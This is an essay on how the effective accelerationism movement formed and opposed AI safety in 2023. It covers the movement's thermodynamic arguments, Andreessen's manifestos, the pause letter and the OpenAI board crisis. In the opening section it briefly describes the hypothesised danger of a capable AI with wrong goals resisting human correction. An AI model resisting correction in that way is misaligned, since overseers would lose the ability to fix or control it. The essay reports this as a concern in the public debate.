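# Effective accelerationism in 2023: how e/acc became a named opposition to AI safety

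## What e/acc was and what it argued before 2023

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that wants technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. It took shape on Twitter in 2022 in opposition to two overlapping camps, AI safety and the effective altruism (EA) movement. AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. EA began with a data-driven approach to charitable giving and later took up the dangers of AI, as Kevin Roose recounts in *The Automation Race* (2023). People in both camps worried most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue what its makers intend, a problem the field calls alignment. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist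 correction and might succeed, so one failure could end in human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which the camps call existential risk. For a long time few people shared this concern. In *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Nadia Asparouhova traces the concern to the online forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which turned to AI risk in 2005.

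### The founding

Early in the Covid pandemic, a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users began meeting late at night on Spaces, the platform's live audio chats, to talk about where the world was going. Asparouhova reports that many of them worked at large technology companies and used pseudonyms so they could complain without getting in trouble at work. The best known, Beff Jezos, was a theoretical physicist who had joined one of those companies to work on machine learning and quit after three years. (Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon.) In May 2022 he announced "effective accelerationism" in a tweet, which he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. He and three other pseudonymous users, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle, also put out a newsletter on the idea. The name combines "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", an older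 family of theories that call for intensifying capitalism and technology.

In a Twitter Space in 2023, Jezos gave a largely non-philosophical motive for starting e/acc. He said friends who worked on powerful technologies were getting depressed "because the whole system tells them that they are bad", so he wanted to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, dismissed both EA and e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer on the technology industry's old impulses, and Jezos's remark about heroes gives that reading some support. But he was speaking about a year after the fact, and e/acc's arguments may still merit a response even if the movement began as a way to console engineers.

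### The argument of the Notes

On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord published the argument in point form as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They claimed that life arose through what the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation, in which matter driven by an outside energy source rearranges itself into forms that are good at absorbing free energy (energy available to do work) and releasing it as heat. From this they drew a general law that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy (loosely, disorder). They argued that replication follows from this law, because more copies use more energy, and that evolution and intelligence are special cases of it. In their view, intelligence works on a shorter timescale than evolution and lets an organism spot patterns that help it get resources.

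They then extended the argument from organisms to economies. They described companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and argued that a market steers resources towards whichever of them have utility for civilisation. Capitalism, in their account, is "hence a form of intelligence", constantly reshaping civilisation to capture whatever energy or utility lies around it. This argument depends on a change in the meaning of "utility". At the start the word means something like energy that matter can use, but here it means value to civilisation, and no physics connects the two. A forest fire, for example, converts free energy to entropy very quickly but does civilisation little good.

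Jezos and bayeslord contrasted this self-organising process with central control, which they expected to fail. They argued that regulators work with crude models that typically capture only the first- or second-order effects of an intervention. Society is chaotic, and information decays on its way up a hierarchy. Even a state that could watch everything would have to plan with models simple enough for humans to follow. Planners also like to suppress variety because a uniform society is easier to steer, but a system needs variety to adapt. They concluded that the free market should discover what new technologies are for, and said the "anti-AGI factions of EA" had this wrong.

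This part of the case does not depend on thermodynamics, and a sceptic of e/acc could accept much of it, but it supports less than e/acc's proponents wanted. If nobody can predict how a chaotic society will respond to a new rule, nobody can predict how it will respond to a new kind of mind either, and that is at least as good a reason for caution. The natural reply is that markets correct their mistakes as they go, but they can do so only if someone survives the mistake, and people in AI safety doubted that this would be true of AGI.

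Jezos and bayeslord concluded that e/acc means having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and following the "will of the universe", their term for a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations.

### What the physics supports

England built on a real result. In 1999 Gavin Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, derived an exact link between the entropy a process produces and the odds of seeing it run backwards:

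$$\frac{P_F(+\sigma)}{P_R(-\sigma)} = e^{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant. $P_F(+\sigma)$ is the probability that the process produces that much entropy, and $P_R(-\sigma)$ is the probability that the same process, driven in reverse, undoes it. A process is $e^{\sigma}$ times more likely than its reverse. That factor is about 2.7 at σ = 1 and about 22,000 at σ = 10, and for anything big enough to see it is so large that the reverse never happens. Crooks's example was a piston that compresses a gas and then lets it expand at the same rate. The relation covers systems in contact with a heat bath at constant temperature. It was useful to England because it holds however hard an outside force drives those systems.

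But it compares a process only with its own reverse. Water is overwhelmingly more likely to run down a hill than up it, but you can't tell from that which of two valleys it will end in. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022), crediting an anonymous referee, makes this point about England's theory. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, though not necessarily more likely than completely different paths from the same starting point.

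Comparing the likelihood of two futures requires dividing one such relation by another, as Perunov, Marsland and England did in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). The result depends on four quantities. An outcome is more likely if it corresponds to more microscopic arrangements (is more disordered), if only low barriers separate it from the start, and if the system gives off more heat on average on the way there. It is less likely if that heat varies a lot between possible histories. E/acc used only the average heat. Perunov and colleagues wrote explicitly that their theory does not predict that maximising average dissipation alone leads to a likely outcome.

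In the simplest model by Perunov and colleagues, a particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, equally likely to hop left or right. An outside force then makes the energy of the left-hand state, and of the barrier in front of it, rise and fall together. This makes hops to the left more likely, and those hops reliably release heat. But to get a result that depended on dissipation alone, they had to design the force so that the chance of hopping back stayed equal on both sides.

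This work gives e/acc some support. Without invoking natural selection, the three physicists argued that driven matter has a general tendency towards states that form through unusually reliable absorption and dissipation of energy. But this tendency assumes that other things are equal, which they often aren't. Marsh cites a simulated toy chemistry, by England and two colleagues, in which the driven system ended in states that absorbed less work than the ones before. In a passage quoted in connection with the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, England warned that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

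Living things also don't always work better when they dissipate more. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, at fuel concentrations from 1 to 10 millimolar. Its efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell, while dissipation kept rising.

The claim about replication probably draws on an earlier paper by England, from 2013, which gives a minimum for the entropy a self-replicator must produce, set by the ratio of its growth rate to its decay rate. That minimum is a requirement for replication and doesn't cause it, just as needing fuel doesn't cause cars to be built. The bound also may not apply to organisms. The paper defines "decay" as the replicator turning back into the exact ingredients it came from, and Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not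 bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argued that no physically consistent replicator can both grow and decay in this way at fixed per-capita rates. Organisms can instead decay into waste products, but no universal law relates the rate of that separate process to the dissipation from replication. Jezos and bayeslord could not have known of this criticism in 2022.

The argument's largest extrapolation is from driven systems to the universe. England's theory requires an outside force that does work on the system, but *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that, as far as anyone knows, no such force acts on the universe. The essay also considers entropy as a measure of success. Mercury, which has no life, takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as Earth does. Supermassive black holes account for over twenty orders of magnitude more entropy than all the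 stars, so maximising entropy would mean throwing matter into them.

### Fisher's theorem

The case for competition rests on a second scientific idea, the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Jezos and bayeslord write that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness, so a society that wants to stay adaptable must keep that variance.

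The *Notes* are right about this much, as a simple example shows. If two equally common types of organism leave an average of 1.0 and 1.2 offspring, mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. After one generation, the fitter type makes up 1.2/2.2 of the population, or about 54.5 per cent, and mean fitness has risen to about 1.109. The gain of about 0.009 is the variance divided by the original mean, 0.01/1.1. If both types had left 1.1 offspring, the variance would have been zero and mean fitness would not have changed.

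Fitness here means only leaving more copies, and selection raises it whatever trait produces it. If the second type is a bacterium that resists antibiotics, mean fitness rises by the same 0.009. If firms grow the way organisms breed, which the theorem does not establish, then a firm that outsells its rivals by hiding a defect also raises average fitness. Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. After enough generations in the example, only the fitter type is left. Jezos and bayeslord wanted to protect variety by leaving competition alone, but something has to keep supplying that variety. The source could be mutation, new firms or a competition regulator, though a regulator conflicts with e/acc's case for leaving competition alone.

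### From what happens to what should

Even if the science had held up, the argument would still face an old philosophical problem, that a description of how the world is does not by itself tell anyone how it ought to be. The LessWrong essayist noted that infant death was part of nature's way for most of history, and people did not feel obliged to stick to it. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that her nutrients return to the soil.

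E/acc's answer to the objection is that resistance is futile. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a manifesto of the movement in which the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and "going back is not an option". This doesn't meet the objection, because being unable to stop a process is not a reason to speed it up. The answer is also hard to reconcile with having a movement. Jezos and bayeslord wanted to help the process accelerate and complained that over-regulation slows it down. If regulation can slow it, people have a choice about its speed and need reasons for the speed they choose.

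A better version of the answer leaves physics out. A society that holds back will lose ground to others that don't, so restraint by one of them achieves little. The *Notes* hint at this when they predict that an adaptive system will in time outperform a static one. This is a serious point about rivalry between companies and countries, and it bears on whether anyone could slow AI down, but it does not settle whether the winner of the race would be worth having. The objection succeeds, leaving the *Notes* with a value judgement that more intelligence and more growth are good, which needs its own defence.

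### Would humans survive it?

In the *Notes*, e/acc's founders professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Parts of the movement, "e.g. Beff", were post-humanists, who held that consciousness would have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They considered attachment to the human form a prejudice that later ages would see much as we see the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They added that humans would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had feared evolutionary offshoots. Roose quotes the phrase "creating unthinkable next-generation lifeforms" from an early manifesto. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT who directs the safety advocacy group StakeOut.AI, told Roose that e/acc was "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI".

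Bayeslord demanded that people stop tweeting that e/acc opposed alignment work. "Reliability engineering is valuable work", he wrote, in a statement that Asparouhova quotes without a date. She adds that he and Jezos had both said repeatedly that they supported aligning AI with human welfare. They objected to letting fear guide technology.

One can hold both positions, since making a machine reliable does not settle whether machines should eventually succeed us. Park's charge goes further than the text in one respect, because Jezos and bayeslord did not call for getting rid of people. They wrote about intelligence spreading beyond biology, but made no provision for people. They reassured readers that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, but this depends on the same thermodynamic and evolutionary bias, which does not follow from the physics. They also predicted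 that competition would favour higher intelligence, which is close to what people in AI safety feared.

E/acc and EA shared the ambition of cosmic expansion. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, considers the futures they hope for "more or less identical" and places the two about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies. That is a fair comment on their shared ambition, but it understates their disagreement over whether AGI might kill everyone first, which was what people were arguing about.

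### The debt to Nick Land

Much of e/acc's view of capitalism came from Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and did more than anyone to popularise accelerationism. Land saw capitalism as an autonomous force that was remaking society, and he wanted to intensify it. He wrote that capitalism and AI would meet in a "techno-capital singularity", which Roose explains as the point where technology outstrips our ability to contain it. The *Notes* describe the same singularity as the limit that e/acc hopes to reach sooner, and credit Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

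e/acc was much more optimistic than Land. His work is hostile to putting humans at the centre of anything, and readers have found in it the disintegration of the species. Jezos and bayeslord told much the same story as good news, in which civilisation grows, consciousness spreads and engineers are the heroes. They argued from thermodynamics, while Land had drawn on French theory, science fiction and the occult. They also did not adopt his later politics. Land moved to the far right and came to regard democracy as a brake on acceleration, whereas e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites.

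## From the pause letter to the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, March to October 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, gave e/acc a specific proposal to oppose. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They said they did not want to halt AI development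 in general.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, and the count later passed 31,000. Early signatories included Elon Musk, AI research pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque. The NZ Herald noted that few people from the leading laboratories signed.

The laboratories' leaders did sign a second statement, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its single sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or any other policy, because the organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories and pointed out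 that Meta's leaders were missing. People in AI safety could now say that even the people building AI were worried, though their opponents soon offered a less flattering explanation for the signatures.

### Critics outside e/acc

Much of the early criticism of the pause came from people outside e/acc. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, called it "a terrible idea" on Twitter. In April he discussed it online with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and a LessWrong user posted the conversation as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun said that delaying research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He accepted governments regulating products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aeroplanes, but opposed regulating research and development.

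LeCun and Ng both thought AGI was decades away, and most of their case against the pause depended on that. LeCun said it was too early to discuss how to make such systems safe, because nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist. Ng imagined that AGI would take fifty years and could not see how a six-month pause would help the remaining forty-nine and a half years of work. His reasoning is fair if AGI is fifty years away, but if it were five years away, six months would be a tenth of the time left to prepare.

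Ng accepted precaution in principle. Some supporters of the letter had compared it to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Ng thought those rules were right because a modified virus could escape and infect people, but he saw no realistic way for an AI to do the same. So he and the signatories differed mainly over how plausible the danger was. Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, added that a pause was unworkable unless governments enforced it, and that government enforcement would do even more harm to competition and innovation. He also admitted that "AI doomsayers" had done much better than optimists at framing the debate.

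A second group of critics thought the signatories were worried about the wrong things. The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and all four promptly distanced themselves from the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* attributed the harm to what people and corporations do with automated systems, and called for rules on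 transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The pause letter's signatories raised propaganda and lost jobs, so the charge that they ignored present harms is a little too strong. But they did not mention racist or sexist bias, or the working conditions of the people behind AI systems.

### E/acc's own objection

LeCun, Ng and Gebru's group all accepted some regulation, but e/acc's founders objected in principle to slowing down. Jezos, quoted by Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, said the old culture war had been between left and right, but now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". Bayeslord wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". If the *Notes* are right that central controllers always know too little, even a well-run pause with sensible protocols would be a mistake.

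E/acc's view of AGI also set it apart from the other critics. LeCun and Ng called for calm because they thought AGI was far off, whereas e/acc supporters hoped to bring it about sooner. Gebru, who had also criticized the letter, dismissed e/acc and called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

In a Twitter Space in March 2023, Grimes, a musician who moves in technology circles, told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out." She said they were causing people to "panic at non-profits and agitate for government regulation", and warned them that powerful people were watching. Her warning was sensible, because people who hear that AI will produce new lifeforms and that nobody can stop it may well ask their government to intervene. But there is little sign that e/acc provoked the pause letter, whose signatories blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories.

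### How far e/acc spread

Audience figures for e/acc are striking but uncertain. The Free Press reported in December 2023 that the first Twitter Spaces, mostly just Jezos and bayeslord talking, drew fewer than ten people. Later sessions drew dozens, and by the end of the year they ran a few times a week and drew up to 10,000 listeners. The reporter, Julia Steinberg, gave no source for these numbers and did not say whether 10,000 people listened at once or over a whole evening. That figure is also a maximum, and a famous guest can raise attendance on a single night. Roose reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had started to show up.

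The label "e/acc" spread through user profiles over the same months. Business Insider published an article about it on 28 July. In September, The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) named Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, among those who had added the tag on X, formerly Twitter. The Information published its own article in early October. Asparouhova also lists Chris Prucha, co-founder of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee, co-founder of Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official, among those whose attention e/acc caught, though she says only that "some" of the people on her list used the label.

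Adding "e/acc" to a profile takes almost no effort. It shows that someone wants to be seen on e/acc's side, which is informative when that person is a prominent investor using his own name, but it doesn't show that he has read the *Notes*, accepts their thermodynamics or would welcome humanity's replacement. One Twitter user quoted by Studio Dirt called the tag "pronouns for tech people". According to the same article, most of those who displayed it were ordinary users hoping to be grouped with the likes of Andreessen. Some of the famous supporters also had business ties. Tan, for example, invested in the start-up that Jezos ran under his real name. I have found no count of profiles with the tag, so the evidence shows little more than that it was fashionable among some well-known investors and founders.

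Asparouhova notes that many of the people who took up e/acc did not work on AI. She argues that they were reacting to a decade of criticism of their industry. The public admired young founders in the early 2010s, but later grew angry over rising rents, addictive products and political strife. After the 2016 presidential election, many people blamed technology companies for Donald Trump's victory. Some technologists felt remorse, some turned to politics, and others decided that America had stopped valuing progress. In her account, e/acc offered relief from the shame, which fits Jezos's stated wish to make heroes of engineers.

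Her essay is sympathetic to e/acc and relies on its founders' words and her own reading of the culture, not on a survey of followers. Still, her argument has support from outside the movement. Ng complained in April that media sentiment had swung "too far" towards seeing technology as bad, and he thought this fed the fear of AI. But resentment doesn't explain why e/acc took off in 2023 rather than 2019. ChatGPT's success and the pause letter are the obvious candidates.

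### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen, who had co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, had his own grievance. He described having a "front row seat" at the fights over content moderation on social media. On 6 June, a week after the extinction statement, he published a long essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He said in an interview that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

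Andreessen argued that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, that AI will add to it, and that developing AI is therefore "a moral obligation". He saw the opposition to AI as a moral panic and explained it with a theory from economics. Baptists campaigned for the prohibition of alcohol in 1920s America because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while bootleggers wanted legal sales banned because they sold alcohol illegally. The bootleggers got rich, and Andreessen thinks such campaigns usually end this way. His modern example is the banking reform after the 2008 crisis, when people who wanted to break up the biggest banks helped to pass a law that the banks then turned to their advantage.

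In AI, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source developers (who publish their software for anyone to use). This was his answer to the signatures on the extinction statement. It was plausible, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed a government licence for makers of the largest models, and an established company can afford a licence more easily than a new one.

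The charge fits the pause letter less well. A halt at GPT-4's level would have held back the leading companies, and few of their employees signed. It might have suited companies that were behind, such as Mostaque's, but a rule can serve somebody's interests and still be needed. Andreessen concedes that the Baptists may be right and says that attacking people's motives isn't enough.

He replied only briefly on the merits, arguing that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a "category error" because AI is mathematics and code, is not alive and has no goals. He also asked what evidence could prove the fear wrong, and compared the people who hold it to an apocalyptic cult.

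The question about evidence is a good one. But a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue an objective. A chess program does so, and people in AI safety feared that a very capable system would pursue the wrong one. Andreessen had also promised every child an AI tutor that was "infinitely compassionate". The critic Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, complained that Andreessen credits AI with virtues when praising it but treats it as mere code when defending it.

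Andreessen was more careful about jobs. He argued that machines make goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new work. He fully accepted one danger, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He said that most of those things are already crimes and that governments should work with companies to use AI for defence, an idea that Vitalik Buterin later made the centre of his alternative to e/acc. Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would win. He wanted to let large companies, start-ups and open-source projects all build as fast as they could, with no protection for the large companies.

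### The techno-capital machine

Andreessen's June essay does not mention e/acc, but four months later he openly embraced it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on a16z's website on 16 October (Andreessen 2023). He begins with economic growth, which he argues can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth.

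Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Nick Land. In his account, new technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money for other things. Because human wants are endless, entrepreneurs keep inventing new goods and employ more people and machines to make them. The best ideas survive competition and combine into better ones, and the cycle starts again. For Andreessen, accelerationism means deliberately driving this process so that it never stops.

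He used the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage to argue that people would always have work. Under this principle, even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest from others. The principle is sound, but it shows only that people will have something worth selling, not what wage they will get. If machines can do the same work for almost nothing, that wage could be very low.

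Much of this resembles the *Notes*, including the description of a market as "a form of intelligence". But Andreessen left out the thermodynamics and was far more enthusiastic about human beings. He insisted that the machine "works for us" and looked forward to a population of 50 billion or more. Readers could accept most of his case without accepting e/acc's physics or its indifference to whether life is biological.

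He then listed his enemies, which he called "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". For six decades, he wrote, a "mass demoralization campaign" had worked against technology under names that included existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. He singled out the precautionary principle, which he blamed for blocking civilian nuclear power. That example is his best evidence that caution can do damage. The list as a whole is less helpful because it puts people who fear extinction and people who study bias in one campaign, although the two groups had spent the spring attacking each other.

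The Manifesto ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints". @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, but only because the list is alphabetical by first name and their handles begin with a symbol. Even so, Andreessen had told a large audience to read two pseudonymous Twitter users alongside Smith and Friedrich Hayek.

### Is slowing AI "a form of murder"?

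Andreessen's most quoted claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been slowed are "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, changed the claim slightly by replacing "deceleration" with "regulation". Some regulation, such as a rule on watermarks, need not slow AI by much.

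The claim contains a truth that advocates of a pause should accept. If AI speeds up the discovery of a cure, people will die because it came late, and they count as much as anyone else. But Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause. He leaves out any that speed might cause, and the dispute was about those. Counting only people now alive, a delay saves lives on average if

$$\Delta p \times N > D$$

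where $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of human extinction, $N$ is the world's population of about 8 billion, and $D$ is the number of deaths that AI would have prevented in the meantime. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year. A six-month pause then costs 500,000 lives, and it is worth that price if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. An extreme case favours Andreessen much more. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could prevent every one of those deaths and the pause put this off by six months, the cost would be 30 million lives and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 270.

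None of this shows that a pause would have been right. Ng thought six months would achieve almost nothing, which would make $\Delta p$ close to zero. It could even be negative, if a pause let less careful developers take the lead. But these are arguments about probability, and calling delay murder doesn't help to settle them. It is also hard to see why the word would apply to preventable deaths from delay but not from haste. Andreessen named car crashes among the deaths AI could prevent, while Ng's example of an irresponsible product was a self-driving car that kills people.

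### The reception, and Andreessen's interest

Andreessen maintained that techno-optimism was "not a political philosophy" and that its adherents were not utopians. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed on both points. The text supports him, since Andreessen lists socialism and "statism" as enemies and wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". Ezra Klein, in The New York Times, called the outlook "reactionary futurism". The Manifesto does borrow from the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, and it lists him among its "saints".

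404 Media argued that Andreessen was attacking a straw man. Hardly anyone opposes technology in general, and people argue instead about how to use it and who decides. Andreessen would leave those decisions to markets, which gives investors like him more say than most people. Brian Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, told the site that even they had objected to particular uses of machines that forced them into factories and lowered their wages.

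Andreessen was open about his stake, ending the June essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could. The Manifesto also answers the charge of self-interest, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. This supports his case that innovation usually benefits other people. But 2 per cent of a very large sum is still a strong motive, and an average over past technologies is little evidence of whether a particular new one is dangerous.

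In June 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger". An investor who makes money when AI companies grow quickly has at least as much reason to play down the danger as they have to exaggerate it.

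## The OpenAI crisis, the unmasking of Beff Jezos and what followed

On Monday 6 November 2023, hundreds of AI enthusiasts packed a three-storey nightclub in San Francisco for a party called "Keep AI Open". In The New York Times, Roose called it "a coming-out bash of sorts" for e/acc. Grimes, who in March had warned e/acc's founders that they were freaking people out, played a DJ set, and a banner read "Accelerate or Die". Posters with the gun-rights slogan "Come and Take It" showed a neural network and the chips that run one instead of a gun. Jezos helped produce the event, Baker-White reported in Forbes's *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (2023).

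The party was named after a demand of e/acc's followers, who wanted developers to publish AI software for anyone to use and did not want big corporations to control it. OpenAI, which had held its developers' conference several blocks away a few hours earlier, did not publish its strongest models. Even so, within two weeks e/acc's best-known supporters were siding with OpenAI's chief executive against his board.

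### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to make sure that AGI benefits all humanity. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as chairman and resigned soon afterwards. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University.

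Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs. By Monday afternoon more than 95 per cent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Sutskever apologised for his part in the dismissal and joined those asking for Altman back. On Tuesday 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

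### How it became a story about e/acc

The directors said almost nothing more in public, and other people offered explanations. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon. Jezos wrote that effective altruists had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt", and advised readers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, collected these posts and found the mood widespread in Silicon Valley. The investor David Sacks, for example, wanted to replace the directors with founders and investors and turn the non-profit into an ordinary company.

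Journalists soon divided the industry into the same two camps. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* contrasted "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, with "boomers", who supported e/acc. It listed LeCun and Ng as boomer sympathisers, although both had argued that AGI was decades away and neither wanted to hasten the arrival of humanity's successors. A month later The Free Press described the crisis as "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future" and concluded that, with Altman back, "the e/accs are in control".

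Some evidence supports this account. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. At a staff meeting the day after the dismissal, Sutskever suggested that the board had to act for OpenAI to build AGI that benefits everyone, and some employees took him to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Shear had publicly called for a slowdown in advanced AI. OpenAI also had links to e/acc. Will DePue, an OpenAI employee, had designed the e/acc logo, and Altman had once joked to Jezos, "you cannot out-accelerate me".

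The strongest claim came from a single unnamed source, who told The Free Press that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". Signing the letter that made this threat is poor evidence of that, because employees had other reasons to sign. Altman was popular, and many of the staff held shares in a company that investors valued at up to $90 billion. Even Sutskever, who led the revolt against Altman, signed days after voting to dismiss him, and later said he did it to keep the company from being destroyed.

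Altman was also an awkward hero for e/acc. The Free Press acknowledged that he did not use the label himself. He had signed the extinction statement in May and asked Congress to regulate AI, which in Andreessen's terms made him a likely bootlegger. The Economist noticed that companies in the lead tended to sell closed models and favour stricter rules, while those catching up preferred open-source software and fewer rules. This commercial division fits Altman better, and it places him with the "doomers".

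### Why the board did it

Officials at OpenAI denied from the first weekend that safety was the cause. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on the Saturday that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication". Shear said he had checked the reasoning before he took the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, in a post that Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduced in full. He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Lightcap was not on the board, so his word carries limited weight, and Shear's use of "specific" does not rule out a more general worry about safety.

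OpenAI's new directors then hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the previous board had dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety, security, "the pace of development" or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its powers but had rushed, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI had an interest in a finding that let Altman stay, and it released only a summary. Still, the finding that safety was not the cause matches the later sworn testimony of the people who dismissed him.

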